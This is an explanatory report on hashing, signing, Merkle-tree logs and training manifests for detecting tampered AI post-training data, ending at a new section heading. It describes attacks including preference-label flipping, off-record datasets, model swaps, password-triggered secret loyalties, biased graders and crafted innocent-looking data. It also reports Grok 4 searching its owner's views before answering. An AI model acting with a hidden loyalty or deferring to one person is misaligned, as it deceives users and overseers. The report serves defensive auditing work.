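# Cryptographic Commitments and Provenance Records for AI Post-Training Data

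## How post-training can be tampered with, and the cryptography used to record it

Large language models are built in two phases. Pre-training fits the model to a very large body of text, and post-training then shapes its behaviour through fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences and reinforcement learning. Anyone who can add material to post-training can change how the model responds to everyone who later uses it, and the finished model contains no readable list of the material used to train it.

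Cryptographic commitments and provenance records would supply such a list. The developer would compute a short fingerprint of each input, and the people responsible for the input would sign a provenance record stating where it came from and what they did to it. Both would go into a log that nobody could edit unnoticed. A training run's manifest would list every input to that run, with fingerprints. These records are meant to let an auditor find off-record data, meaning data that influenced the model but appears in no manifest. Software updates and web security have relied on the cryptographic parts for decades. Applying them to training is new, and people disagree about how much an auditor could learn from the result.

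### What enters post-training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects example conversations written by people or another model, each pairing a request with a good reply. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each word of the good reply more probable. An insider could tamper with this stage by adding a few hundred conversations in which the reply steers the user towards a particular company.

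In preference training, a rater, human or machine, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In the classic version, the developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The developer fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The main model then trains to earn high scores. Because the reward model is trained on one dataset and then used in the next stage of training, a slight bias in it affects every answer it scores there. Someone could introduce that bias by flipping labels in the comparisons or by swapping the reward model's file for another.

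In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as programming exercises, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a reward model, or a language model following written instructions. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model generates the attempts during training, and they become training data, so nobody can list that data in advance. A complete record has to include either the attempts, saved during the run, or enough information to regenerate them afterwards.

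Post-training also uses inputs that don't look like data. Developers write a model specification, a document describing how the model should behave, and use it to produce examples and instruct graders, so one altered sentence can affect thousands of training items. Code determines which examples the system loads and which it filters out. Settings determine the learning rate, the mix of datasets and the number of passes over each. Random seeds determine the order of the examples and the random choices made in generating answers, so nobody can closely repeat the run without them. The starting weights are also an input, and if they are compromised, the trained model can be too.

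Most post-training data is private, so fewer people are able to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, contrast it with pre-training data, which an outsider can poison by planting text on the public web without knowing whether it will survive filtering. Poisoning post-training data mostly requires inside access, but an insider can read the filters and write data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly. They note that outsiders can still poison it where a developer trains on user feedback, by eliciting the answers they want and then rating them highly. A manifest would have to cover that feedback as well.

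### Secret loyalties and the people who could install them

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) name hostile states and AI company executives among the possible principals, and report that simple secret loyalties can already evade audits that are limited to a model's outputs. If a model's maker instead publishes a specification with an instruction to favour the maker, the loyalty is open, and customers and regulators can read the instruction and object.

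Secret loyalties differ in how often they act and in how much they leave to the model's judgment. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper by the research organisation Forethought, treats these as two scales. A coding model that inserts the same flaw whenever it sees a particular password is at the narrow end of both. At the broad end, a model looks in every conversation for a chance to help its principal and decides how to do it. The difference matters to anyone reading a training record because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, simple backdoor methods leave the trigger in plain text in the training data, where a reader could find it.

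Writers disagree about who poses the greatest threat. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers of AI systems in general and insiders as moderately likely, but note that a state may recruit an insider. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, focus on seizures of power and are most concerned about the leaders of AI projects. They argue that a chief executive could direct the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that executive, and that this generation could do the same to its successors, without any other person knowing.

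The controls that restrain other employees may not restrain executives. A senior leader may have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that would otherwise catch tampering. Davidson and colleagues therefore want information security that holds against senior executives, and audits that cover training data and code as well as the model. Junior engineers pose a different risk because they have direct access to the data and weights and draw less attention than an executive would, as Banerjee and Aarne observe.

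The best-known example of a deployed model favouring one person is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 9 July 2025. When asked for an opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour at his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning included a search of Musk's posts, and it answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of the two sides.

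The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, did not explain this. The copy Willison extracted did not mention consulting Musk. He guessed that the model had connected the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and he thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the result. xAI gave much the same explanation in its statement of 15 July. It described the behaviour as one of a couple of "issues" it had investigated and mitigated, though it did not use the word "unintended". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) read the statement as an admission of unwanted responses. To fix the problem, xAI added a line to the system prompt telling the model not to take its answers from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

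If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty, since nobody installed one and the searches were visible. Kwon and colleagues nevertheless cite a deployed model, apparently Grok 4, that "systematically" consulted one individual's views, a stronger word than Willison's mixed results support. The episode does show that outsiders could not check xAI's explanation. They could read the prompt, but they could not search the post-training data for conversations or graders that rewarded deference to Musk. A provenance record would have given an auditor a starting point for that search.

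Two earlier incidents at xAI show how prompts differ from training. In February 2025, users spotted a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a new employee, said Musk was not involved, and credited the open prompts with exposing the change, which the company reversed (Fortune, 2025). In May, xAI announced that an unauthorised prompt change had circumvented its code review, according to VentureBeat, and began publishing the prompts. Both changes were plain text, so people could find them by reading. A training example's effect is spread across billions of weights, so anyone who wants a readable record of the example has to make it before training.

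### Hashes and commitments

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common standard, returns 256 bits, or 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single character produces an unrelated hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

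Two properties make hashes useful as evidence. Nobody can feasibly work out an unknown file from its hash, unless the file is easy to guess, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one by brute force takes around 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years.

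The second property matters especially against insiders, because an insider may write both files. With a weak hash function, the insider could prepare a harmless dataset and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, log the harmless one, and train on the harmful one. This is a practical concern with older hash functions. In 2017, researchers published two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256.

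A hash identifies an exact string of bytes, regardless of what they mean. If an engineer saves the same conversations again with different line endings, the hash changes even though the text of the conversations doesn't. Developers would therefore have to agree on a fixed format before hashing, or their logs would contain many false alarms.

A developer can also use a hash to commit to data without showing it. A commitment is a published value that fixes some data now and lets others check it later. In the simplest method, the developer chooses a long random number s, joins it to the data m, and publishes C = H(s, m), where H is the hash function. At the audit, the developer hands over s and m, and the auditor recomputes C. The developer cannot substitute different data, because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

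The random number keeps the data secret even when it is easy to guess, as much training data is. A preference label has two possible values, "first answer better" and "second answer better", so an outsider who saw a plain hash of the label could hash both and see which one matched. Mixing in 32 random bytes makes such guessing infeasible. The timing of publication also matters, because a developer who keeps the commitment private until after the training run could compute it then and commit to a false record.

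### Digital signatures

A commitment fixes what the data were, and a digital signature shows who vouched for them. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer produces a signature by combining the private key with the message or, usually in practice, with the message's hash. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then check whether the signature is valid. If the message is altered after signing, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

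In a provenance record, one employee might sign for a dataset's source, another for its filtering, and a manager for its approval, while the training system signs to confirm that a given run loaded it. Each signature shows that someone with the key endorsed exactly those bytes. It does not show that the signer read the data, was honest about its origin, or was authorized to use the key. It also does not show when the record was signed, because the signer supplies the date. The signed records have to go into a log to provide reliable evidence of their order.

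### Merkle trees and append-only logs

A developer could commit to a million records at once by publishing the hash of one file that contains them all. But to check a single record, an auditor would need the whole file, including everything the developer wants to keep confidential. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, avoids this problem. The developer hashes each record, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, remains.

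The arithmetic can be done by hand with a toy rule that combines a left value L and a right value R into the last two digits of 7L + 3R. Suppose eight datasets, D1 to D8, have the fingerprints 12, 47, 83, 05, 61, 30, 94 and 26. The first pair gives 7 × 12 + 3 × 47 = 225, which becomes 25. The other three pairs become 96, 17 and 36. At the next level, 25 and 96 give 463, which becomes 63, while 17 and 36 give 227, which becomes 27. At the top, 63 and 27 give 522, so the root is 22.

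```
                     22
           63                  27
      25        96        17        36
    12  47    83  05    61  30    94  26
    D1  D2    D3  D4    D5  D6    D7  D8
```

Suppose an auditor holds the root, 22, and wants to know whether D3 is in the tree. The developer provides D3, its neighbour's fingerprint, 05, and two numbers from higher in the tree, 25 and 27. The auditor computes D3's fingerprint, 83. Combining 83 with 05 gives 96, 25 with 96 gives 63, and 63 with 27 gives 22, which matches the root. This is a proof of inclusion, and the auditor has seen none of the other seven datasets. If someone had altered D3 so that its fingerprint became 84, the same steps would have given 03, then 84, then 69, which does not match the root.

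The toy rule is useless for security because the values 80 and 12 also combine to 96, so a cheat could replace D3 and D4 with datasets bearing those fingerprints and leave the root at 22. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is infeasible. Working designs also mark single records and combined pairs differently before hashing, so that nobody can pass off one as the other. They mix a random number into each record's hash so that neighbouring values in a proof do not reveal guessable data.

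The proof for one of eight records needed three hashes because the tree has three levels above the records, and 2^3 = 8. Each further level doubles the tree's capacity. Nineteen levels hold only 2^19 = 524,288 records, while twenty hold 2^20 = 1,048,576, so proving that a record is among one million takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, those hashes total 640 bytes, while the full list of a million hashes would take 32 megabytes. Going to two million records adds one hash to the proof.

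People can add entries to an append-only log but cannot change or remove any without detection. A simple version includes the hash of each entry in the next one, so a change to an early entry changes every hash after it. A Merkle tree allows a quicker check. Suppose the auditor recorded a root of 63 when the log held only D1 to D4, and the log now holds eight datasets and has a root of 22. The developer supplies one number, 27, and the auditor confirms that 63 and 27 combine to 22. This shows that the larger tree still contains the first four datasets unchanged. In real logs, the old entries rarely form one complete branch of the new tree, so the proof takes a few more hashes, but it stays about as short as a proof of inclusion. Public logs of website certificates already use such proofs so that browsers can detect undeclared certificates.

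These checks work only if the auditor has kept the earlier root. A developer with sole possession of the log can delete an entry, recompute every hash, sign the new root and present a tree that passes every test. It can also maintain two logs and show a different one to each auditor. To detect either kind of tampering, someone outside the company must hold the old roots and compare them with the new ones. An outside co-signer, an independent party that signs each state of the log, could do this.

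In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced a finding that bears on the choice of signatures for such a log. They said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected schemes, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are built to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat, but that the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to the new standards.

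Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the P-256 and Ed25519 curves commonly used for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thought RSA and the larger curve P-384 might serve as a stopgap, and that ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard, was sound. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk. Valsorda acknowledges that his post is a quick reading of a guarded text. Even so, the risk matters for provenance logs, which must stay convincing for years, because anyone who can forge an old signature can fabricate an approval.

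ML-DSA is therefore the safer choice for a new log. Its signatures are larger, at up to 4,627 bytes compared with 64 for Ed25519, but one signature on the root covers every record beneath it, so they add little storage. Valsorda's summary doesn't list any hash function among the weakened parts, so an old root that an outsider has stored remains good evidence even if its signature no longer is. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

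### Four claims about a training record

A developer that says its training data is "logged and signed" may appear to be promising any of four things:

1. The record was not altered.
2. The record is complete.
3. The weights came from the recorded inputs.
4. The recorded inputs are harmless.

Hashing and signing alone establish only the first, and only if the hash function is sound, only authorized signers hold the private keys, and someone other than the developer holds earlier roots.

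A hash covers only what someone chose to hash, so the tree cannot show that the record is complete. Suppose an executive has a ninth dataset loaded straight into the training job. The root is still 22, all eight proofs of inclusion still work, and every signature is genuine. Comparing the total size of the log with that of the data would not help much, because the missing file may be tiny. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the pre-training data were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

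Even a complete list of inputs does not prove where the weights came from. Someone might train a second model elsewhere and substitute its weights for the legitimate ones, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack. They recommend signing the checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. An auditor can then confirm that the deployed file is the one that left the training system, but not what computation produced it. The training job may have skipped a recorded dataset, or trained on one fifty times when the settings specified one pass. A proof that the recorded inputs and nothing else produced the weights would also show that the list of inputs for that run is complete. This would make it much more useful than a signed list, but such a proof has to involve the computation itself.

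An insider may also log the harmful data openly. If someone has skewed the preference comparisons in D3 towards a principal, D3 still gets a hash, a place in the tree and a manager's approval like any other dataset. Whether a reviewer notices the skew depends on the data and the reviewer, and cryptography doesn't help. Investigators who learn years later what to look for can still examine D3 and see whose key approved it, but only if the developer has kept the dataset, since it can't be rebuilt from its hash. If D3 matches the logged hash, they have the same bytes the model trained on, provided the run really used the logged data.

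## The case for recording everything that enters post-training

Supporters of a complete training record first point to the limits of testing a finished model. Suppose a model serves its principal only when it sees a password of ten random lower-case letters. There are 26^10, or about 140 trillion, such passwords, so an auditor who can only send the model messages has almost no chance of guessing it. If the backdoor is simple, the password appears in plain text in the training data, but an auditor can find it there only if the developer kept the data and included the harmful examples.

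### Plans A, B and C

Tom Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, January 2026), a rough research note, includes data tracking in a wider defence against poisoning. Davidson expects poisoning to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A company may then have its current model do nearly all the work of developing the next one, and a model with a secret loyalty could build the same loyalty into its successors.

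An insider could also put a password into the company's code. Copies of the model would read it, begin serving the principal and pass the password on to further copies. A password might instead only remove the model's safeguards. Davidson finds this less worrying but perhaps much harder to prevent, and points out that an insider could use such a password to take over AI systems that monitor for attacks.

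Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt. It also audits each trained model's behaviour and internals, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B omits the data record, and Plan C includes only the audits. Davidson suspected that frontier companies were on Plan C when he wrote.

Under Plan C, an attacker doesn't need to poison the training data. It is easier to fine-tune a separate copy of the model and swap it in after the official one passes its audit. Once the company prevents swaps, the attacker has to influence the training itself. If the company also tracks the data, the attacker must either get harmful examples past the tracking or let them be recorded. The company can filter recorded examples before training, or save them to guide later audits.

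Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic. AI systems capable enough to create the danger could also speed up the engineering that full tracking requires. But his argument depends on any models a company uses to build the tracking system still being trustworthy when they build it. A company in a race might also spend the extra engineering capacity on something else.

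Davidson would nonetheless put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Companies are most likely to rely on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, so research for that case is urgent. Better techniques could also reduce more danger there, because the danger is greater without tracking. Plan C gets little because no machine-learning technique can stop someone from swapping one file for another. Despite this allocation, he expects Plan B to prove insufficient and would use it only while a company builds Plan A.

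Davidson proposes testing the defences through contests between a red team that poisons a model and a blue team that tries to detect the poisoning. In the Plan A version, the blue team starts with the full data record. The organisers then give the red team more powers, such as inserting large amounts of data at any point, practising against the blue team's filters, or inspecting the model midway through training. If the blue team can't recover by improving its techniques, the organisers look for small extra protections that would let it win again. Davidson reports no results from such contests, so his case for Plan A rests on reasoning about what an attacker would have to do. He adds that if research showed defenders could win only with a complete record, companies might need to start building one well before the danger arrives.

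### What to record and how to store it

Banerjee and Aarne list in more detail what a company would have to build. They suggest keeping datasets on write-once storage, where people can add files but not change existing ones, and requiring several people to approve any modification. The company would then save a modified dataset as a new file and keep the approved version. They also suggest re-hashing the stored files at intervals and keeping copies in separate places, so that staff can replace damaged files.

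Developers clean, filter and reformat a dataset before training on it. Banerjee and Aarne want a log of every change, so that investigators who later find harmful data can work out which step introduced it. The filters need protection too, because an insider could replace a good filter with a less accurate one. Under their proposal, several people would have to approve each filter update, and staff would occasionally test the filters with harmful samples that they should catch.

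For synthetic data, the record would include which model generated each sample, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output appears unrelated to the trait. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only when both models derive from the same base model. An auditor may be unable to recognise such data by reading it, but could at least use the record to find every sample that a suspect model generated.

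Data from outside suppliers would come with a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held it and what they did to it. Suppliers still lack good methods for giving such assurances, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Banerjee and Aarne would also have developers sign each checkpoint together with its data sources, settings and test results, so that an unauthorised change between two checkpoints would show up.

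Their most demanding suggestion is to save the state of training at every step, including the weights before and after the update, the batch of examples and the random seeds. They expect this to create major storage problems. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 10,000 steps would take 1.4 petabytes. A million conversations of 8 kilobytes each would take only 8 gigabytes. Keeping every input to ordinary fine-tuning therefore requires little storage, and the history of the weights takes up most of the space.

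*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, includes a ledger that avoids most of that cost. After each step or at chosen checkpoints, the system records the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, some test results and a commitment to the updated weights. It chains the entries by computing h_t = SHA-256(h_(t−1) ‖ entry_t), where ‖ means joining two pieces of text. The commitments to the weights for 10,000 steps would take 320 kilobytes, at 32 bytes each.

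The identifiers in such a ledger would have to be hashes of the documents, because someone could alter a document without changing its name or number. Even with hashes, the ledger does not independently verify that the training ran correctly, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* makes clear.

### Tools from software security

People who install software usually cannot see how its maker built it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered a product while the company was building it, and SolarWinds then signed and distributed the result. The signature was genuine, so checking it did not reveal the change to customers. An AI developer that signs only its finished model runs the same risk.

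An insider has interfered with model training in at least one known case. According to October 2024 reports cited in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025), ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, fired an intern for doing so.

Software engineers use signed statements to make such tampering easier to trace. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, distinguishes statements about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and other properties (it achieved this test score). A named party signs each statement and loses trust if it is found to be false. The threat of losing trust is useful to customers choosing between suppliers, but it is weaker protection against a secret loyalty, because the company's own leaders may be making the false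 claim and may expect nobody to discover it.

#### Signing the finished model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The signing program hashes every file in a bundle, which may include weights, settings and datasets, and signs the full list of hashes with one signature.

This helps detect the model swaps that Plans A and B are meant to prevent, because a substitute model would not match the signed hashes. But a model that already had a secret loyalty when its developer signed it would match them. The format can cover a dataset that the developer puts in the bundle, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on that dataset. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format in June 2025, they listed details of training data sources as a future addition.

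The Coalition for Secure AI advises signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its release. It also sees value in a second signature at release. An auditor could then compare the two lists of hashes to see whether anything changed.

Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open models at the time, in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Signing and logging the hash took another 0.6 seconds. They also built a commitment to 100 million data entries in 96 seconds. This is little computation compared with training a large model, so computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to keeping a signed record.

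#### Publishing the signatures

Many of these tools rely on Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software that also keeps a public log. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, a developer creates a new key pair for each signature and logs in with an account from a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to that account. The developer signs the file's hash, submits the signature to the log and receives a proof of inclusion. The private key is not needed after that, so there is no long-lived key for a thief to steal.

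The log makes a false signature visible if somebody checks, but does not prevent it. An employee whose account someone else has used, for example, can find the unfamiliar entry. For confidential training data, a developer could log commitments that reveal nothing about the contents, or run a private copy of Sigstore. A private log would need an outside co-signer.

Sigstore's usual signatures also use P-256, one of the elliptic curves that the NSA's advisory put in doubt, so a developer who adopts Sigstore for a long-lived record would have to replace that signature scheme.

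#### Signing each step

A developer could record how a model was made using in-toto, a system for signed statements about the steps of a software build. Each statement lists the files that went into a step and the files that came out, with their hashes. A separate policy lists the expected steps and who may perform them. An auditor can then check that the file leaving the filtering step was the one that entered training, and that an authorized team ran the filter. In-toto cannot check a dataset if nobody makes a statement about it and the policy does not require one.

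SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used standard for what a build's record should contain. It covers the settings that users supply and the files that the build fetches, called dependencies. The record must include users' settings, and whoever relies on the product must check them. The record may omit settings that the build platform chooses, because SLSA treats the platform as trusted. Up to its third level of build security, SLSA also requires only a best effort to list every dependency.

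Both allowances are reasonable for ordinary software, but they cause problems in post-training because an off-record dataset is an unlisted dependency and the people who control the training platform may be among the suspects. To catch them, a developer would have to make the list of dependencies complete and record the platform's own settings.

SLSA may be more useful for bought data. Its draft addition, *Dependency provenance*, describes a signed record for each outside component that a company admits. The record covers where the component came from, which system admitted it, and the results of checks on its integrity and its publisher's signature. A developer could issue the same kind of record for every delivery from a data supplier. The record would show what arrived but not whether one of the supplier's employees had tampered with it beforehand.

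*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adapts these methods to language models. Its record of a training run covers the data and how the run samples it, the code, software environment, main settings and seeds, hardware, and the run's start, end and outputs. Before a dataset or model enters a trusted environment, an automatic gate checks the signed record, then admits the file, blocks it or holds it for a person to examine. Tan and colleagues present a plan for testing the gate but no results, and they warn that it cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

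*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a working version of a similar system, built at Intel. The software hashes each file that enters or leaves a stage of development and records what the stage did. It runs inside a protected area of the processor, which isolates it from the rest of the machine and supplies the signing key. Each stage's record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a finished model back through training and filtering to the original data. An append-only log stores the results.

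The signed records use a format from C2PA, a standard that was first widely used in photography and journalism to trace where images came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends this approach to training datasets and models.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues ran it while fine-tuning the older language model BERT and a search-ranking system built on models with about two billion weights. They had not yet extended it to training spread over several protected machines, and hardware support for protecting work on GPUs, the chips that do most large-scale training, was still immature. The tests therefore show that the idea works on a small scale, but they give little guidance about how much time Atlas would add to a frontier run on thousands of GPUs.

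Spoczynski and colleagues say that the log makes undeclared inputs detectable. That holds for files that pass through the stages Atlas monitors, but data that reaches the training job by another route would not appear in the log.

### A manifest entry, field by field

The following entries come from the manifest of an invented training run, run 17. They combine the fields that Tan and colleagues list with the records that Banerjee and Aarne want.

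| Field | Dataset | Reward model | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Support conversations, version 3 | Helpfulness scorer, version 5 | Settings for run 17 |
| What the hash covers | 48,200 conversations in a fixed format | All weight and vocabulary files | The complete settings file |
| Origin | 32,000 conversations from a supplier; 20,000 from checkpoint 6 | Run 15, which has its own manifest | A copy of run 16's settings |
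| Changes | Removed 2,300 duplicates; filter 9 removed another 1,500 | None since run 15 | Raised support conversations from 5% to 8% of the mix |
| Use in run 17 | One pass during fine-tuning | Scores attempts in reinforcement learning | Sets the learning rate, data mix and seeds |
| Signers | Purchaser, filter operator, reviewer | Training system, evaluation lead | Run owner, second engineer |
| Storage | Write-once, two sites | Write-once, two sites | Write-once, two sites |

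The figures in the dataset's entry have to add up. The team started with 52,000 conversations and removed 3,800, which leaves 48,200. If the file held 48,450, an auditor would know that 250 conversations had no recorded source. An insider could get around this check by replacing 250 conversations instead of adding them. To catch that, the auditor would rerun the duplicate remover and filter 9 on the original files and compare the hash of the result with the one in the manifest. This works if both programs always produce the same output from the same input, and it takes far less computation than repeating any training.

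The entry for the reward model refers to another manifest. If someone flipped preference labels before run 15, every field for run 17 could still be accurate, because the altered labels would be among the inputs to run 15. The auditor therefore has to follow the references back, including those for checkpoint 6, which generated 20,000 of the conversations. A developer that starts keeping records halfway through a series of models will be missing the start of the chain.

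The configuration deserves as much attention as the data because it controls how strongly each dataset affects the model. A few hundred skewed conversations might have little effect at 0.1% of the training mix but a large effect at 10%. Tan and colleagues propose recording some of these settings as hashes. Hashing keeps the settings confidential, but an auditor also needs the original file to read them.

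A full manifest would have similar entries for the starting weights, the training code, the graders and the model specification. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends putting dataset hashes in an append-only log before training starts, so that nobody can tailor the list to the run afterwards.

### An audit that finds a forty-first file

Suppose run 17's manifest lists 40 inputs. The auditor fetches all 40 from the write-once storage, hashes them and finds that every hash matches. The signatures and proofs of inclusion are also valid. The auditor now knows that these are the files the developer registered, but not whether the run read anything else.

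The auditor next asks the storage team for a list of every file that run 17 read. The storage system compiled this list automatically, recording each file's hash as it served the file. The list has 41 different hashes, 40 of which are in the manifest. The other belongs to a 1.2-megabyte file that the run opened eleven minutes after it began. A file that size could do real damage, because it could hold all 250 documents from the backdoor experiment mentioned earlier. Those documents averaged about 1,150 tokens each, according to Banerjee and Aarne, which comes to just under 1.2 megabytes in total at a typical four bytes per token.

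The auditor found the extra file by comparing the manifest with a record that somebody else kept. The manifest's hashes did not expose the file on their own, because they would have matched whether the run had read 40 files or 400. But they made the comparison reliable, because an insider who gave the extra file the name of a registered dataset would still have produced a forty-first hash. Checking the files one by one also works however small the extra file is.

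The job scheduler, which assigns training jobs to machines, also records who started run 17 and with what command. In this example, the command named a folder that is not in the registered configuration. The explanation may be innocent, such as a test set that someone forgot to register, but the auditor has to open the file to find out. If someone has deleted it, the auditor can still tell from its recorded hash and size that it is missing, and may recover it by searching the backups for the same hash.

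Storage records would not reveal every addition. Someone could hide examples inside a software package, leave them on a machine's local disk after an earlier job, or have the run download them from the internet. To close these routes, the developer would also have to register the software, clear the disks between jobs, and block or log network connections.

Ordinary software builds need a similar combination of evidence. *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a handbook from the consultancy VirtusLab, describes a build's provenance as information joined from several systems, none of which has all of it.

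A developer could also prevent the extra read. If the storage system served run 17 only files whose hashes were in the run's manifest, the request for the forty-first file would fail and be logged. Staff would need a way to add forgotten files to the manifest, and an insider might use it too, but the system would record who made each addition and when.

These checks work only if no one person can alter both the manifest and the records used to test it, which depends on who signs the entries and who administers the storage. They also show only what the run read. Linking the weights to the manifest requires evidence from the computation itself. *Training Witnesses* (2026), for example, proposes a sampling-based method for checking that a run did not use particular data.

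### Recording reinforcement learning

In-toto and SLSA work best when a build's inputs exist before the build starts. In reinforcement learning, the manifest can list the tasks and graders in advance, but the model produces its attempts during the run, so they need a second record that is extended as training proceeds.

For each attempt, that record would include the task, the version of the weights that produced the attempt, the random seed, the full text, the grader's version and the score. The version of the weights is easy to overlook, but large systems often generate attempts on one group of machines while another group updates the model, so an attempt may come from weights that are several updates old. Banerjee and Aarne note that the weights change so often during training that there is no stable hash to check them against. A ledger that links steps by their hashes, like the one in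 *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, could at least establish the order of the versions and which attempts went into each update.

Saving the attempts is safer than relying on seeds to regenerate them, because tiny rounding differences between machines can change one word of an answer, and everything after that word may differ too. The storage required can be manageable. A run with 1,000 steps, 512 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each task produces about 8.2 million attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and four bytes per token, the text takes up roughly 330 gigabytes, less than three copies of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example.

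Attempts that use tools are harder to record. If the model searches the web during a task, the pages it reads influence its answer, and they may have changed by the time of the audit. The record has to include the pages as the model saw them. It also has to include the output of any program the model runs and of any other model that plays a user or colleague.

Even a complete set of attempts can look harmless if someone has tampered with the grader. Suppose the model writes four programs for one task, and each passes the tests and scores 1.0. A common training method compares each score with the group average. All four scores equal the average, so training on this task doesn't favor any of the programs.

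Now suppose an insider adds a line to the grader's code that gives an extra 0.2 points to any program using a certain company's cloud service. One of the four does so and scores 1.2, which raises the average to 1.05. That program is now 0.15 above average, and the others are 0.05 below. Training then makes the model more likely to use that company's service. All four programs are normal, working code, so a reviewer would have to look at the scores and the grader's code to find evidence of the change.

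For this reason the manifest has to treat graders as training data. For a grader made of automatic tests, it needs a hash of the grader's code and of the tests. A reward model needs the kind of entry shown in the table. If a language model does the grading, the developer must record its weights, its written instructions and the scores it gave, since it may score the same attempt differently the next time. If another team maintains that model and updates it during the run, the record also needs the model version that produced each score. When both the attempts and the grader are recorded, an auditor can grade a sample again and compare the scores, or test how a grader responds when only a company's name changes.

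Data created during training carries a further risk. Davidson describes an attacker who copies the weights partway through a run and fine-tunes the copy to be secretly loyal. The attacker calculates how the two sets of weights differ, then searches for innocent-looking examples that would push the original model in the same direction. Davidson poses this as a research question and does not claim that it works. As a precaution, he suggests accepting data generated midway through training only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin.

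Staff could examine such data individually in ordinary fine-tuning, where it would be rare. But in reinforcement learning it makes up most of the training data, and nobody could read 8 million attempts. Vetting would have to consist largely of automatic checks that each attempt came from the recorded weights, answered a registered task and was scored by a registered grader.

The training system would write most of these records. Someone who controlled its code could have it save one set of attempts and train on another, and the ledger would still be internally consistent. An auditor would have to recompute some of the training steps and compare the results with the saved weights to detect this.

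## The case for checking that the weights came from the recorded data

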